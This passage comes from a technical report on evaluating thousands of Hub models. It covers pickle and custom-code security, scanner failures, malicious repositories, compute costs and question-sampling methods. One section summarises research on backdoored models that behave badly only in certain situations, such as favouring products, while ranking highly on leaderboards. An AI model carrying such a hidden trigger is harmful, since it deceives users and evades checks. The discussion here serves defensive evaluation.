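Pickle is still common among older models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The share is much lower among more recent uploads. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same popularity threshold to 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3%. The difference probably exaggerates the improvement a little, because Kellas and colleagues went by file extension, whereas Qin and colleagues checked doubtful files more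 carefully.

If a repository has both formats, an evaluator can load the safetensors copy and ignore the pickle one. Repositories with only pickle are harder to handle. Kellas and colleagues put these at 21% of popular models, although their count of 4,553 such repositories would make it 27%. PyTorch has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of harmless functions. Kellas and colleagues compared that list with the functions used in 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would reject. If the rest are similar, an evaluator who accepts only safetensors and the restricted loader would lose about 3% or 4% of popular repositories. That seems a small loss in exchange for never opening a pickle file without restrictions.

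A configuration file is enough to describe a standard network, but a new design may need code that the transformers library does not yet contain. The uploader can include that code in the model's repository, and the library will download and run it if the user turns on trust_remote_code. The code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user runs. DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese reasoning model, includes such code.

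*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories on the Hub, or 1.74%. The Open LLM Leaderboard refused models with custom code because, according to an early version of Hugging Face's FAQ, "we don't want to run just any kind of code on our cluster." The policy excluded few models, but some of them were among the most original.

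### What scanners and isolated machines prevent

The Hub scans every upload. According to Siddiq and colleagues, it uses a general virus scanner, a scanner for pickle files, a tool that looks for leaked passwords, and products from two outside security companies. Scanning catches known kinds of attack, but an automatic evaluator would find the verdicts hard to act on. In Qin and colleagues' sample, 8,859 pickle files had a valid result from the Hub, of which 5,840 were marked "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". An evaluator that skipped everything marked "caution" would lose about a third of these files.

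Even an "unsafe" result is a weak signal among popular models, because Qin and colleagues classed all 21 of those files as benign. In their tests, PickleScan, the pickle scanner that the Hub uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 benign files. Scanners also miss malicious files. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past leading scanners, and Qin and colleagues describe further gaps. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious files in their test collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. However, the collection includes attacks that they found themselves and designed DITTO to catch, so DITTO may do less well on new ones.

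Scanning weight files also reveals little about custom code. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan and similar tools on the repositories they studied, and the tools flagged nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. Tools made for program code raised many alerts, but few were meaningful. One that searched for traces of malware flagged 7% of the repositories with custom code, but more than four-fifths of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format.

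An evaluator should therefore expect some hostile files to get through, and load each model on a machine with nothing worth stealing. The machine should have no passwords, no access to other jobs, and no internet connection once the download has finished, and the operator should wipe its disk afterwards. As of October 2025, none of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied gave users comprehensive isolation for custom code.

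Isolation protects everything outside the machine but not the score, because custom code running beside the harness could in principle read the answer key or change the result. The answers should therefore be marked on another machine, which receives only the model's written answers. Coding benchmarks need isolation even if the weights are in a safe format, because the harness has to run the programs the model writes. The harness Red Hat describes has a separate setting for permitting this.

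### Malicious uploads

In May, The Next Web (2026) reported that researchers had found hundreds of malicious models on Hugging Face. The problem seems to be growing. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. Almost all malicious models use pickle, and some steal passwords or give an outsider control of the machine.

Hundreds of malicious models among roughly three million is about one in 10,000, and the true rate may be higher because this counts only those that somebody found. At that rate, someone who downloads a few well-known models a year faces little risk, but an evaluator that loads every model on the Hub will load every malicious one the scanners have missed. Even a project the size of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with its 11,000 models, could expect to load about one malicious model if it chose models at random and accepted any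 format.

Safe file formats would not have prevented the harm in a case from the same month. HiddenLayer (2026), in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, described a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. It included a script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The repository was among the most prominent on the site and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. There were probably far fewer victims, because the first version of HiddenLayer's report called the count "likely artificially inflated" and the theft required someone to run the script. An evaluator that loaded only the weights would not have run the script, but one that chose models by download count might well have selected this repository early.

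A model can also be harmful without containing hostile code. Its maker can train it to behave badly only in certain situations, for example by favouring particular products. The weights are ordinary numbers in a safe format, so neither a malware scanner nor an isolated machine will detect anything wrong. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) showed that such models can still rank highly on leaderboards, whether they write text, turn text into numbers for search, produce speech or generate images.

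Suri and colleagues argue that a high rank would help such a model spread, because people use leaderboards to decide what to download. Of the 24 leaderboards for generative models they reviewed, 13 accepted outside submissions. Users are also willing to try modified versions of well-known models. Fine-tunes and other derivatives made up about 38% of downloads of text-generating models in the month the researchers examined. The study found no one using a leaderboard this way, so it shows only that the attack is possible. But a hub-wide evaluation would rank models from far more unknown uploaders than any existing leaderboard does, and a benchmark score is no evidence that a model is safe to use.

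## Estimating the compute, money and carbon

Once a model loads and runs, the cost of testing it depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. Companies that host language models charge by the token, usually more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. The bill for a whole evaluation is then

$$\text{cost} = M \times R \times Q \times (t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

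where $M$ is the number of models, $R$ the number of times each one takes the test, $Q$ the number of questions, $t$ the tokens read or written per question, and $p$ the price per token.

The hidden-gems study makes a good first example, because Kahana and colleagues limited how much a model could write. About 1,500 of their 2,500 questions needed short answers of at most 50 tokens, and about 1,000, in mathematics and coding, allowed up to 512. That averages 235 tokens per question. Each model took the test twice. Suppose a question is 150 tokens long. *LongCapHarness* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long texts, uses a hosted price for Llama 3.1 8B of $0.02 per million tokens read and $0.04 per million written. For 10,000 models of that size, the bill is

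$$10{,}000 \times 2 \times 2{,}500 \times \frac{150 \times 0.02 + 235 \times 0.04}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 620 \text{ dollars}$$

or about six cents a model.

An evaluator could not buy at that price. A hosting company can charge so little for Llama 3.1 8B because it keeps the model loaded and serves many customers at once, and nobody does this for an obscure fine-tune. The evaluator has to rent a GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, and pay for the time spent downloading and loading the weights. A model with 8 billion weights usually takes up 16 GB, so 10,000 of them come to 160 terabytes. If each needs ten minutes to download and load on a GPU that rents for $2.50 an hour, this adds about $4,200, nearly seven times the cost of answering the questions. Adapters are cheaper to evaluate because the base model can stay loaded while the evaluator swaps the add-ons. They made up 818 of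 the 2,026 models in the study.

### From HELM's 2022 bill to a current one

Estimates based on older test suites are far higher. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) tested 30 models and recorded how much computing each one used. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, gives 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours per open model and assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, rents for $2.50 an hour. Evaluating 10,000 models would cost $13.5 million at 540 hours each ($1,350 per model). It would cost $105 million at 4,200 hours each, the figure for the 176-billion-weight model BLOOM.

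The $13.5 million is a poor guide to what the job would cost now. HELM is a heavy suite. It put about 850,000 prompts through a typical open model, totalling 600 million tokens, partly because many prompts included five solved examples. It also ran on older hardware. The 540 hours are for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights that ran mostly on A100s, the generation before the H100. GPT-J has only 6 billion weights but took 860 hours, nearly 90% of them on RTX 2080 Ti cards, which Nvidia made for gaming. Neither model used an H100, so multiplying their hours by an H100's rental price overstates the cost.

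Token prices give a better estimate. In 2022, HELM used 423 million tokens to evaluate Curie, an OpenAI model with 6.7 billion weights, which cost $846 at the list price of $2 per million. Hosted input tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model, now cost a hundredth of that, or $0.02 per million. At that price, the 611 million tokens HELM used for GPT-J would cost about $12, and the same evaluation of 10,000 models would cost about $122,000. Output tokens cost more, but this makes little difference because HELM's answers are mostly short. Charging the output price for every token would double the total.

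*PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge video, offers a rough check on the cost of renting GPUs. The researchers ran two small Gemma models themselves on its 630 pairs, using an H200, a newer Nvidia GPU. The runs took 0.4 and 0.9 hours and cost $1.69 and $3.61. Hosted models used 23 to 68 million tokens on the same pairs. If the Gemma models used similar amounts, a test the size of HELM would cost between $15 and $95 per small model. A reasonable current estimate for running 10,000 small models on the whole suite is therefore between $100,000 and $1 million.

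GPU rental prices vary by provider and over time. *AquiLLM* (2026) found H100s in September at about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist providers and $7 to $11 from the largest cloud companies. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* had reported a 40% rise in rental prices. Because prices change, a budget in GPU-hours will stay useful for longer than one in dollars.

### Judges and long answers

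A small model can still take a lot of compute to test if another model has to grade its answers. *GISTBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand a user's interests, needs 162 H100-hours for Llama 3.1 8B. Running the model takes 54 of those hours, and running the judge, a Llama with 70 billion weights, takes the other 108.

*MedHELM* (2025), a suite of 35 medical benchmarks, uses a panel of models to grade open-ended answers. Grading cost $768 and $792 for two Claude models, about as much as generating their answers. The total for Llama 3.3, a much cheaper model, was $940. If its grading cost about the same, grading accounted for more than 80% of that total. These dollar figures are upper limits because they assume that every answer runs to its maximum length. Even so, an evaluator on a small budget would do better to choose tests that a simple program can mark.

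The other large expense comes from models that reason at length before they answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports typical lengths of 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per question. At 15,000 tokens, one pass through 2,500 questions takes 37.5 million tokens, or 64 times the maximum under Kahana and colleagues' limits. This would cost $15 for Gemma 4 31B and $58 for Qwen3.5-27B at the hosted prices *Reasoning Shift* lists.

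The cost of running the same test can vary widely between models. On *OenoBench* (2026), a set of 3,266 questions about wine, Llama 3.1 8B cost one cent to run and got 1,976 questions right. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cost $10.54, about a thousand times as much, and got 2,517 right.

The table converts these examples to 10,000 models, with GPU time at $2.50 an hour for GISTBench and the original HELM figure.

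| Test | Model | Cost per model | Cost for 10,000 such models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OenoBench | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.01 | $100 |
| PlaylistEval | Gemma 4 E4B | $1.69 | $16,900 |
| OenoBench | DeepSeek-R1 | $10.54 | $105,400 |
| HELM, at current token prices | GPT-J 6B | $12 | $122,000 |
| GISTBench | Llama 3.1 8B | $405 | $4.1 million |
| MedHELM | Llama 3.3 | $940 | $9.4 million |
| HELM, at 540 GPU-hours | GPT-NeoX 20B | $1,350 | $13.5 million |

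### How the Open LLM Leaderboard paid

Hugging Face avoided most of this expense by using spare hours on its own cluster. It tested more than 3,000 models this way between June 2024 and January 2025, each on a single server with eight GPUs, according to its *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025). The leaderboard reported each model's carbon emissions, which can be converted into GPU-hours and dollars.

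Hugging Face's *C02 calculation* gives the formula:

$$\text{kg of CO}_2 = \text{hours} \times 5.6 \text{ kW} \times \frac{269.8 \text{ g per kWh}}{1{,}000}$$

Eight H100s draw at most 5.6 kilowatts, and electricity in Virginia emits an average of 269.8 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The estimate therefore counts about 1.5 kg of carbon dioxide for each hour on the node.

Some community models with fewer than 10 billion weights reached average scores of up to 35, when the best models of any size scored around 45, and evaluating each of them emitted less than 5 kg of CO₂. Five kilograms corresponds to 3.3 hours on the node, or 26 GPU-hours, which would cost about $66 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. At that rate, evaluating 10,000 small models would cost $660,000 and emit 50 tonnes, roughly what three or four people in the United States emit in a year. Hugging Face ran the models through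 its general-purpose transformers library, so an engine designed to handle many requests at once would probably reduce both figures.

The power and the carbon intensity are constants, so the emissions estimate is proportional to the running time. It is too high whenever the GPUs draw less than their maximum power. It also leaves out heating and cooling the data centre, which add to the true emissions, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* notes for similar estimates. Idle GPUs draw some power anyway, so using spare ones adds less to emissions than the formula suggests.

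Hugging Face compared 2,742 models and found that larger ones generally emitted more carbon, but emissions also depended on how much text a model generated. Comparing the probabilities of fixed options is quick, but for a written answer the model must run again for every token. Two of the leaderboard's six tests, MATH and IFEval, required written answers, and on IFEval the harness gave base models no stop signal, so they could keep generating text up to the limit of 1,280 tokens. When asked for a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without commas, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B made up a rule against words of more than five letters and repeated it for 5,475 characters.

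The energy needed to evaluate a model is hard to predict from its size. Among models of about 7 to 8 billion weights, the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 used twice as much energy as their fine-tunes. Among the 70-billion-weight versions, the official fine-tunes used twice as much as the base models. A hub-wide evaluation could easily use the most energy on broken models that never stop generating text. A strict length limit prevents this but also cuts off models that need a long chain of reasoning to reach the right answer.

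Hugging Face warns that the leaderboard's emissions figures apply only to "our very specific inference setup". For example, some mixture-of-experts models emitted more than expected because they took extremely long to run, even though they use only some of their weights for each token, which should save computing. Another engine might run them much more efficiently, so the figures are a weak basis for choosing a model to run elsewhere.

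### Agent benchmarks

In an agent benchmark, a model may read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single task. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine such benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They spent an average of about $494 on each of the 81 combinations of model and benchmark. At that average, testing 10,000 models on all nine benchmarks would cost about $44 million.

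The average is high partly because many combinations took several runs. The team tried different scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control software around a model) and, for some models, different amounts of reasoning. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later counted 242 runs on the leaderboard, costing about $46,000 in total, or $190 a run. This was a recount of the same leaderboard after the team had added more runs, although the survey of evaluation costs calls it an independent reproduction. In the recount, the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks was roughly $800. At that price, testing 10,000 models would cost about $8 million.

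The leaderboard also included some of the most expensive models available. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, while Google charged $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, because they expected the evaluation to cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole project.

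Small open models would cost much less to evaluate. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists the cheapest run on the leaderboard for seven of the nine benchmarks, and these total about $19. At that price, evaluating 10,000 models would cost about $194,000, plus rent for any extra machines the agents work on. This is probably near the lower limit, since a weak model can get stuck in a loop and use up tokens until the harness stops it. Many models on the Hub would also score close to zero because nobody trained them to use tools, so testing them this way would be wasteful even at a low price.

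The scaffold can matter as much as the model. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40% for $1,577. OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct and Anthropic's with Browser-Use, so an evaluator who used only one scaffold would save money but favour the models that suited it.

A realistic budget also includes money for mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues paid for runs with one customer-service scaffold, then discovered that the scaffold contained examples from the benchmark and had to discard the results.

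### Repeating the runs

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The survey of evaluation costs cites an agent that solved 60% of tasks on a single run, but only 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Running every evaluation eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to $320,000, and the cost of evaluating 10,000 models from $44 million to more than $350 million.

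Repeated runs are poor value if the aim is only to rank the models. Eight runs cost eight times as much as one but reduce the random error from differences between runs by a factor of only about 2.8, because that error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. They don't reduce the error from having only a few dozen tasks. Repeats are more useful for measuring reliability, which requires more than one run, so it would make sense to save them for models that someone is seriously considering using.

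Static tests need fewer repeats. Kahana and colleagues set their models to always choose the most likely next token, so a second run under identical conditions should give almost the same answers. HELM repeated its tests three times, but changed the solved examples in the prompt each time to see how much the choice of examples affected the score.

### Who can pay

An individual can afford to run a static test on a few models. The whole OenoBench project, including trial runs, cost $783, and its makers funded it themselves. Larger projects have relied on donated money and computing. Companies gave the HELM team free credits to test their commercial models, and the open models ran on idle GPUs at several institutions. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences helped fund the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and OpenAI gave credits for testing its models. AquiLLM's developers used an academic allocation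 on a computing system funded by the US National Science Foundation.

Free credits allow tests that might not otherwise happen, but they leave the evaluator dependent on companies whose models it ranks. The survey of evaluation costs warns that "whoever can pay for the evaluation gets to write the leaderboard." This concern is fair for agent benchmarks, where a single leaderboard run has cost as much as $2,829, but much less convincing for short static tests of small models.

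The owner of a hub could probably afford to test every uploaded model, although Kahana and colleagues call this computationally infeasible, which may be true for a university laboratory. If all 3 million models on the Hub were the size of Llama 3.1 8B, running the hidden-gems test on them would cost about $1.4 million at the hosted token price, including ten minutes to load each model. If rented GPUs cost ten times as much per token, the total would be about $3 million. Testing 3,100 new models a day would then cost between $1,500 and $3,200 a day. These figures are rough, because many models on the Hub are not language models and some are far larger, but they are small sums for Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face. Getting millions of models to run may be a bigger obstacle for a hub's owner than the computing bill.

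### What sharing results could save

Some of the money spent on evaluation pays for tests that somebody else has already run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database of results in a common format and estimates the cost of reproducing the results for its roughly 230,000 pairs of model and benchmark. It assumes 1,000 questions per benchmark, with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per question. Two of its three estimates add 60% for a model that grades the answers.

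| Price assumed for every model | Cost per pair | Cost for 230,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A very cheap model, no grader | $0.018 | $4,140 |
| Claude Sonnet, with a grader | $0.96 | $220,800 |
| Claude Opus, with a grader | $1.60 | $368,000 |

Batzner and colleagues consider the two higher estimates more realistic because people mostly evaluate mid-range and top models. But their database covers 22,235 models and includes results from the second Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested thousands of small open models. Pricing every model like Claude therefore probably overstates the cost of evaluating the small ones.

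Other assumptions make the estimates too low. Twenty tokens is far too few for a reasoning model's answer, and the figures exclude agent benchmarks. The database includes results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cost about $40,000 to produce, nearly ten times the lowest estimate for the entire collection. The total could therefore be well above $368,000.

The cost of reproducing the database also doesn't measure the money it saves, since nobody would otherwise have rerun all 230,000 tests. A shared result saves money only if someone else needs that model's score on that benchmark and trusts how it was obtained. This happens most often with well-known models. Even if every model in the database were on the Hub, the database would cover less than 1% of the Hub's models.

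## Testing fewer models on fewer questions

An evaluator can save money by testing fewer models or asking fewer questions. Fewer questions make each score less accurate, and a short formula gives the size of the error in advance.

### How far off a score can be

Suppose a model would get a share $p$ of all questions of some kind right, and an evaluator asks it $n$ of them, picked at random. The score will usually miss $p$ by a little. The typical size of the miss is the standard error:

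$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points with 50 questions, 4.6 with 100 and 0.9 with 2,500. About 19 scores in 20 fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so this model could easily get 61% or 79% on 100 questions. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Fifty questions are enough to spot a broken model, but far too few to tell two good ones apart.

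Picking the highest score makes the error worse. Suppose 2,000 models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and their scores are independent and normally distributed. On average, the top score would be about 3.4 standard errors above 70%. That is about 86% on a test of 100 questions and 73% on a test of 2,500.

The normal distribution fits less well this far from the middle, because no score can exceed 100%. An exact calculation gives the winner about 85% instead of 86% on 100 questions, and 90% instead of 92% on 50. The difference is negligible on 2,500 questions.

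Independence is a stronger assumption. When fine-tunes of one base model answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together because an easy set of questions raises them all, and this narrows the winner's lead. Real models also differ in quality, so only those near the top are likely to come first. The figure of 3.4 standard errors is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

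An evaluator can remove this selection noise by testing the winner again on fresh questions. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will average 70% on them, however lucky it was the first time. Repeating the old questions would not help, because the model would give nearly the same answers again. Retesting the top 20 models on 2,500 new questions takes 50,000 answers, 1% of the 5 million in the first test. The best of those 20 retest scores will still be slightly too high on average (by 1.7 points if all 20 models are equally good), so getting an unbiased score for the final winner requires a third set of questions.

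### Choosing the questions

Many benchmark questions are redundant, because models that get one right tend to get certain others right too. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (*Anchor Points*, 2023) used this to shorten six tests in which a model sorts texts into classes. Using models that had already answered every question, they measured how closely the models' confidence in the right answer to one question correlated with their confidence in the right answer to each other question. They then picked a few questions, the anchor points, so that every other question was closely correlated with one of them. Each anchor counts towards the score in proportion to the number of questions it represents.

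With 1 to 30 anchor points, the method ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt better than random samples of the same size. In one example, a model's answers to 30 anchor points predicted its answers to the other 842 questions with 92% agreement. Vivek and colleagues do not want the method to replace full benchmarks, and they warn that it works poorly when a new model's answers don't follow the pattern of earlier models' answers.

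Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, built on this with item response theory, which the designers of school and university entrance exams use to compare people and questions on a common scale. In its simplest form, a model has an ability $\theta$, and a question has two numbers of its own, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha\theta - \beta)}}$$

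A higher $\beta$ makes the question harder, and a higher $\alpha$ makes the question separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, a model with ability 1 has a 27% chance of answering correctly, and a model with ability 3 has a 73% chance. The researchers allowed for several abilities, since a model can be good at law and bad at algebra.

To shorten MMLU, they collected the answers of 395 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard and fitted the formula to three-quarters of them. They sorted the 14,000 questions into 100 groups with similar values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and kept the most typical question from each group. A new model answers only those 100. They estimate its abilities from these answers and use the formula to predict how it would do on the other 13,900. The final estimate combines this prediction with the model's weighted score on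 the 100.

The estimates missed the full MMLU score by about 2 points on average, and in a test on 99 models, all but one error was within about 4 points. For a model that scores 70%, a random sample of 100 questions would miss by about 3.7 points on average, and reducing that to 2 points would take roughly 330 random questions. Careful selection therefore cuts the number of questions needed for the same average error by about a factor of three. The rest of the 140-fold reduction comes from accepting a less exact score.

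A hub has many specialised models, which could easily not fit the pattern. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 40 models fine-tuned for areas such as code, biology and finance. Estimates for these models were clearly worse when questions were chosen only by which models got them right, but were only slightly affected when questions were chosen with item response theory. That method could still fail on a model that misses easy questions and gets hard ones right, and the researchers recommend refitting it periodically with newer models.

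### A cheap first pass

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, cut the cost of HELM by testing weak models on fewer questions. Far more people care whether a model ranks first or fourth than whether it ranks 31st or 34th. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, places a new model in an existing ranking, starting with a sample of 20 questions. If the model is clearly in 20th place or lower, the test stops there. Otherwise it continues with 50, 200 and 1,000 questions, and finally with all of them, stopping as soon as the rank is precise enough for that part of the table.

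Suppose Heron-Med, the medical fine-tune from the earlier example, ranks 27th after the first pass, and a sample that small can be wrong by up to six places. Its true rank could be 21st at best, which is outside the top 19, so its testing ends. A model that ranked 22nd could really be 16th, so it would go on to the next round.

Flash-HELM used up to 200 times less computing than the full benchmark. The largest reduction corresponds to asking 20 questions from each of HELM's 16 core areas, or 320 instead of about 65,000. On seven new models, the ranks stayed close to those from the full benchmark. Flash-HELM saves the most computing on the weakest models, while a model near the top may need every question. The average saving therefore depends on how many weak models there are, and a hub has many.

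Perlitz and colleagues also found that removing questions from every dataset is better than dropping whole datasets, because the choice of datasets affected the ranking far more than the choice of questions. Even the full benchmark could not reliably separate models ranked next to each other, and the paper called discussing which one was top "pointless". The study covered about 40 models. With thousands, a sample that small could misplace a model by hundreds of ranks, so an evaluator would have to reset the stopping points.

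### When a new model is better than the old ones

Most of these shortcuts use results from models that have already been run on the full test. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, argue that the shortcuts fail when a new model is better than those models, which is often the reason for testing it. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. One experiment used results from a random three-quarters of the models to predict the scores of the rest. The other used results from the weakest half to predict the scores of the top 30%.

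The table gives the average error in points for some of the methods.

| Method | Questions | Similar models | Better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on a random sample | 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 50 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| The tinyBenchmarks method | 50 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average score on a random sample | 100 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Regression uses the earlier models' results to predict a new model's full score from its answers to the sampled questions. It is one of the best methods when the new model is similar to the earlier ones, but one of the worst when the new model is better than they are. The tinyBenchmarks method does much better than regression on these stronger models, but it no longer beats a plain average.

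AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) is the exception. It starts from the new model's average on a random sample, then corrects for whether that sample was easier or harder than the other questions:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{s}_{\text{asked}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar{g}_{\text{not asked}} - \bar{g}_{\text{asked}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{asked}}$ is the model's score on the $n$ questions it answered out of $N$, and the two $\bar{g}$ terms are its average scores on the questions it did and did not answer, as predicted from the earlier models' answers. Suppose Heron-Maths answers 50 of the exam's 1,000 questions and gets 34 right, or 68%. If the method predicts 70% on those 50 and 66% on the other 950, the sample is predicted to be 4 points easier than the rest, and the estimate falls to about 64%. Bad predictions can bias a regression estimate, but here they only make the correction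 less useful.

For better models, the gain over a plain average is modest, with 12.6% less error on 50 questions and only 2.3% less on 200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking more random questions can work just as well. Their claim that a random sample twice as large beats every method, even for similar models, is too strong. By their own averages, 100 random questions give an error of 3.3 points, while regression on 50 gives 2.9.

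Their second experiment is also a severe test, because they fitted the methods without any models from the upper half. In a milder version, Maia Polo and colleagues fitted their method to older ones and tested it on the newest quarter of the models. The average error stayed at about 2 points.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, defend predicting scores for models similar to those already tested, such as successive versions of a model during training. They choose questions that reveal the most about the total score while overlapping as little as possible, then fit a regression that also accounts for pairs of questions. Using full results from 30 models and a new model's answers to 5% of the questions, their method beat the older ones on tests with right-or-wrong answers. It was still generally the best when they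 held out whole families of models, though by a smaller margin.

Bowyer and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that AIPW is the best approach for better models. Their own method tends to overrate the weakest models and underrate the strongest, and they advise against using it on models far outside the range it has seen. Clever selection also appears less important in the latest work. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tests BestRand, which needs full results from only a few models, and finds it about as accurate as the strongest alternatives, even when those can learn from thousands of models.

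Prediction is therefore useful for most models on a hub but risky for the best ones. Most fine-tunes are similar to models already tested, so a short test with regression should estimate their scores reasonably well. A model that seems to beat all earlier ones needs to be tested on a larger random sample of questions or the full benchmark.

### Searching for the best model

Finding the best model does not require an accurate score for all the others. Kahana and colleagues, who found unpopular models that beat the popular ones, treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must find the best of many slot machines with a limited number of coins. Here each model is a machine, and asking it a question uses one coin.

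They start from an existing method, sequential halving. It gives every model a few questions, discards the worse half, gives the survivors more questions, and repeats this until one model is left. They made two main changes:

- All the surviving models answer the same questions, so that none of them gains from an easier set. If two equally good 70% models answer different sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 6.5 points. If they answer the same 100 and only one of them is right on 10% of the questions, it falls to 3.2.
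- The first round cuts the field to 100 models, however many there were at the start. In every tree, most models were more than 10 points worse than the best one, so a short test can remove them. To avoid losing good models at this stage, the first round gets 60% of the budget.

The table below shows roughly how the search through the 650 models of the Qwen 7B tree would proceed with an average of 50 questions per model. This assumes that the published question counts are running totals and that the number of remaining models halves in each later round.

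| Round | Models left | Questions per model so far | New answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 30 | 19,500 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 3,750 |
| 4 | 25 | 300 | 3,750 |
| 5 | 12 | 600 | 3,600 |

This adds up to 35,100 answers, or 54 per model, slightly over the nominal budget. Asking every model all 2,500 questions would take 1.6 million answers.

Kahana and colleagues repeated each search 100 times. The next table shows the average overall accuracy of the model each method chose and, in brackets, its average rank in the tree.

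| Model tree | Best popular model | Standard halving, 10 questions | Adapted, 10 questions | Adapted, 50 questions | Best in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.6 (57) | 71.4 (69) | 72.6 (11) | 72.9 (3.5) | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3 (30) | 77.7 (63) | 78.6 (16) | 79.0 (3.6) | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 (62) | 68.4 (15) | 69.4 (2.6) | 69.5 (1.6) | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 (41) | 71.0 (75) | 72.5 (15) | 73.6 (3.0) | 74.7 |

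With 10 questions per model, standard halving did worse than taking the popular model in three of the four trees, while the adapted search did better in all four. With 50 questions, the adapted search found a model ranked about third on average, at most 1.1 points behind the best. Kahana and colleagues report an average improvement of more than 4.5 points over the popular models, but most of it comes from the Mistral tree, where the popular model was weak. In the other three trees, the average gain was 1.4 points.

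The early cut accounts for most of the improvement at 10 questions per model. Without it, the chosen model ranked about 30 places lower on average. Giving all models the same questions made no consistent difference with 10 questions and made results slightly worse in two trees, but it helped in all four trees with 50.

The experiment shows how well a short test predicts the result of a longer one, but not that the winner is the best model, because the search draws its questions from the same pool of 2,500 that determines the final ranking. By the last round, the finalists have answered about a quarter of that pool. Luck or leaked questions that raise a model's score on the long test can therefore also help it win the search. This makes the search look more accurate than it is, so the winner still needs a retest on fresh questions.

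### From one model tree to a whole hub

Testing 2 million models on 2,500 questions each would take 5 billion answers. An average of 50 questions per model would reduce this to 100 million. But the cut to 100 candidates would not work for all 2 million models at once. A model that gets 79% of questions right, like the best in the Qwen 7B tree, has less than one chance in 1,000 of answering all 30 first-round questions correctly. With so many competitors, luckier models could easily fill the 100 places. Searching each tree separately, or keeping far more models after the first round, would avoid this.

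The total cost also falls by less than a factor of 50 when the search needs 50 times fewer answers, because the evaluator still has to download and load every model. With short answers and the earlier assumptions about loading times and rented GPUs, the total for 2 million models the size of Llama 3.1 8B would fall only from about $1.45 million to $850,000. The search saves much more when answers are long. Generating 5 billion answers of 15,000 tokens each would cost $3 million at Llama's hosted price, while generating 100 million would cost $60,000.

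Kahana and colleagues mention predicting a model's abilities directly from its weights as one way to avoid running every model. So far this works only for small networks and simple tests.

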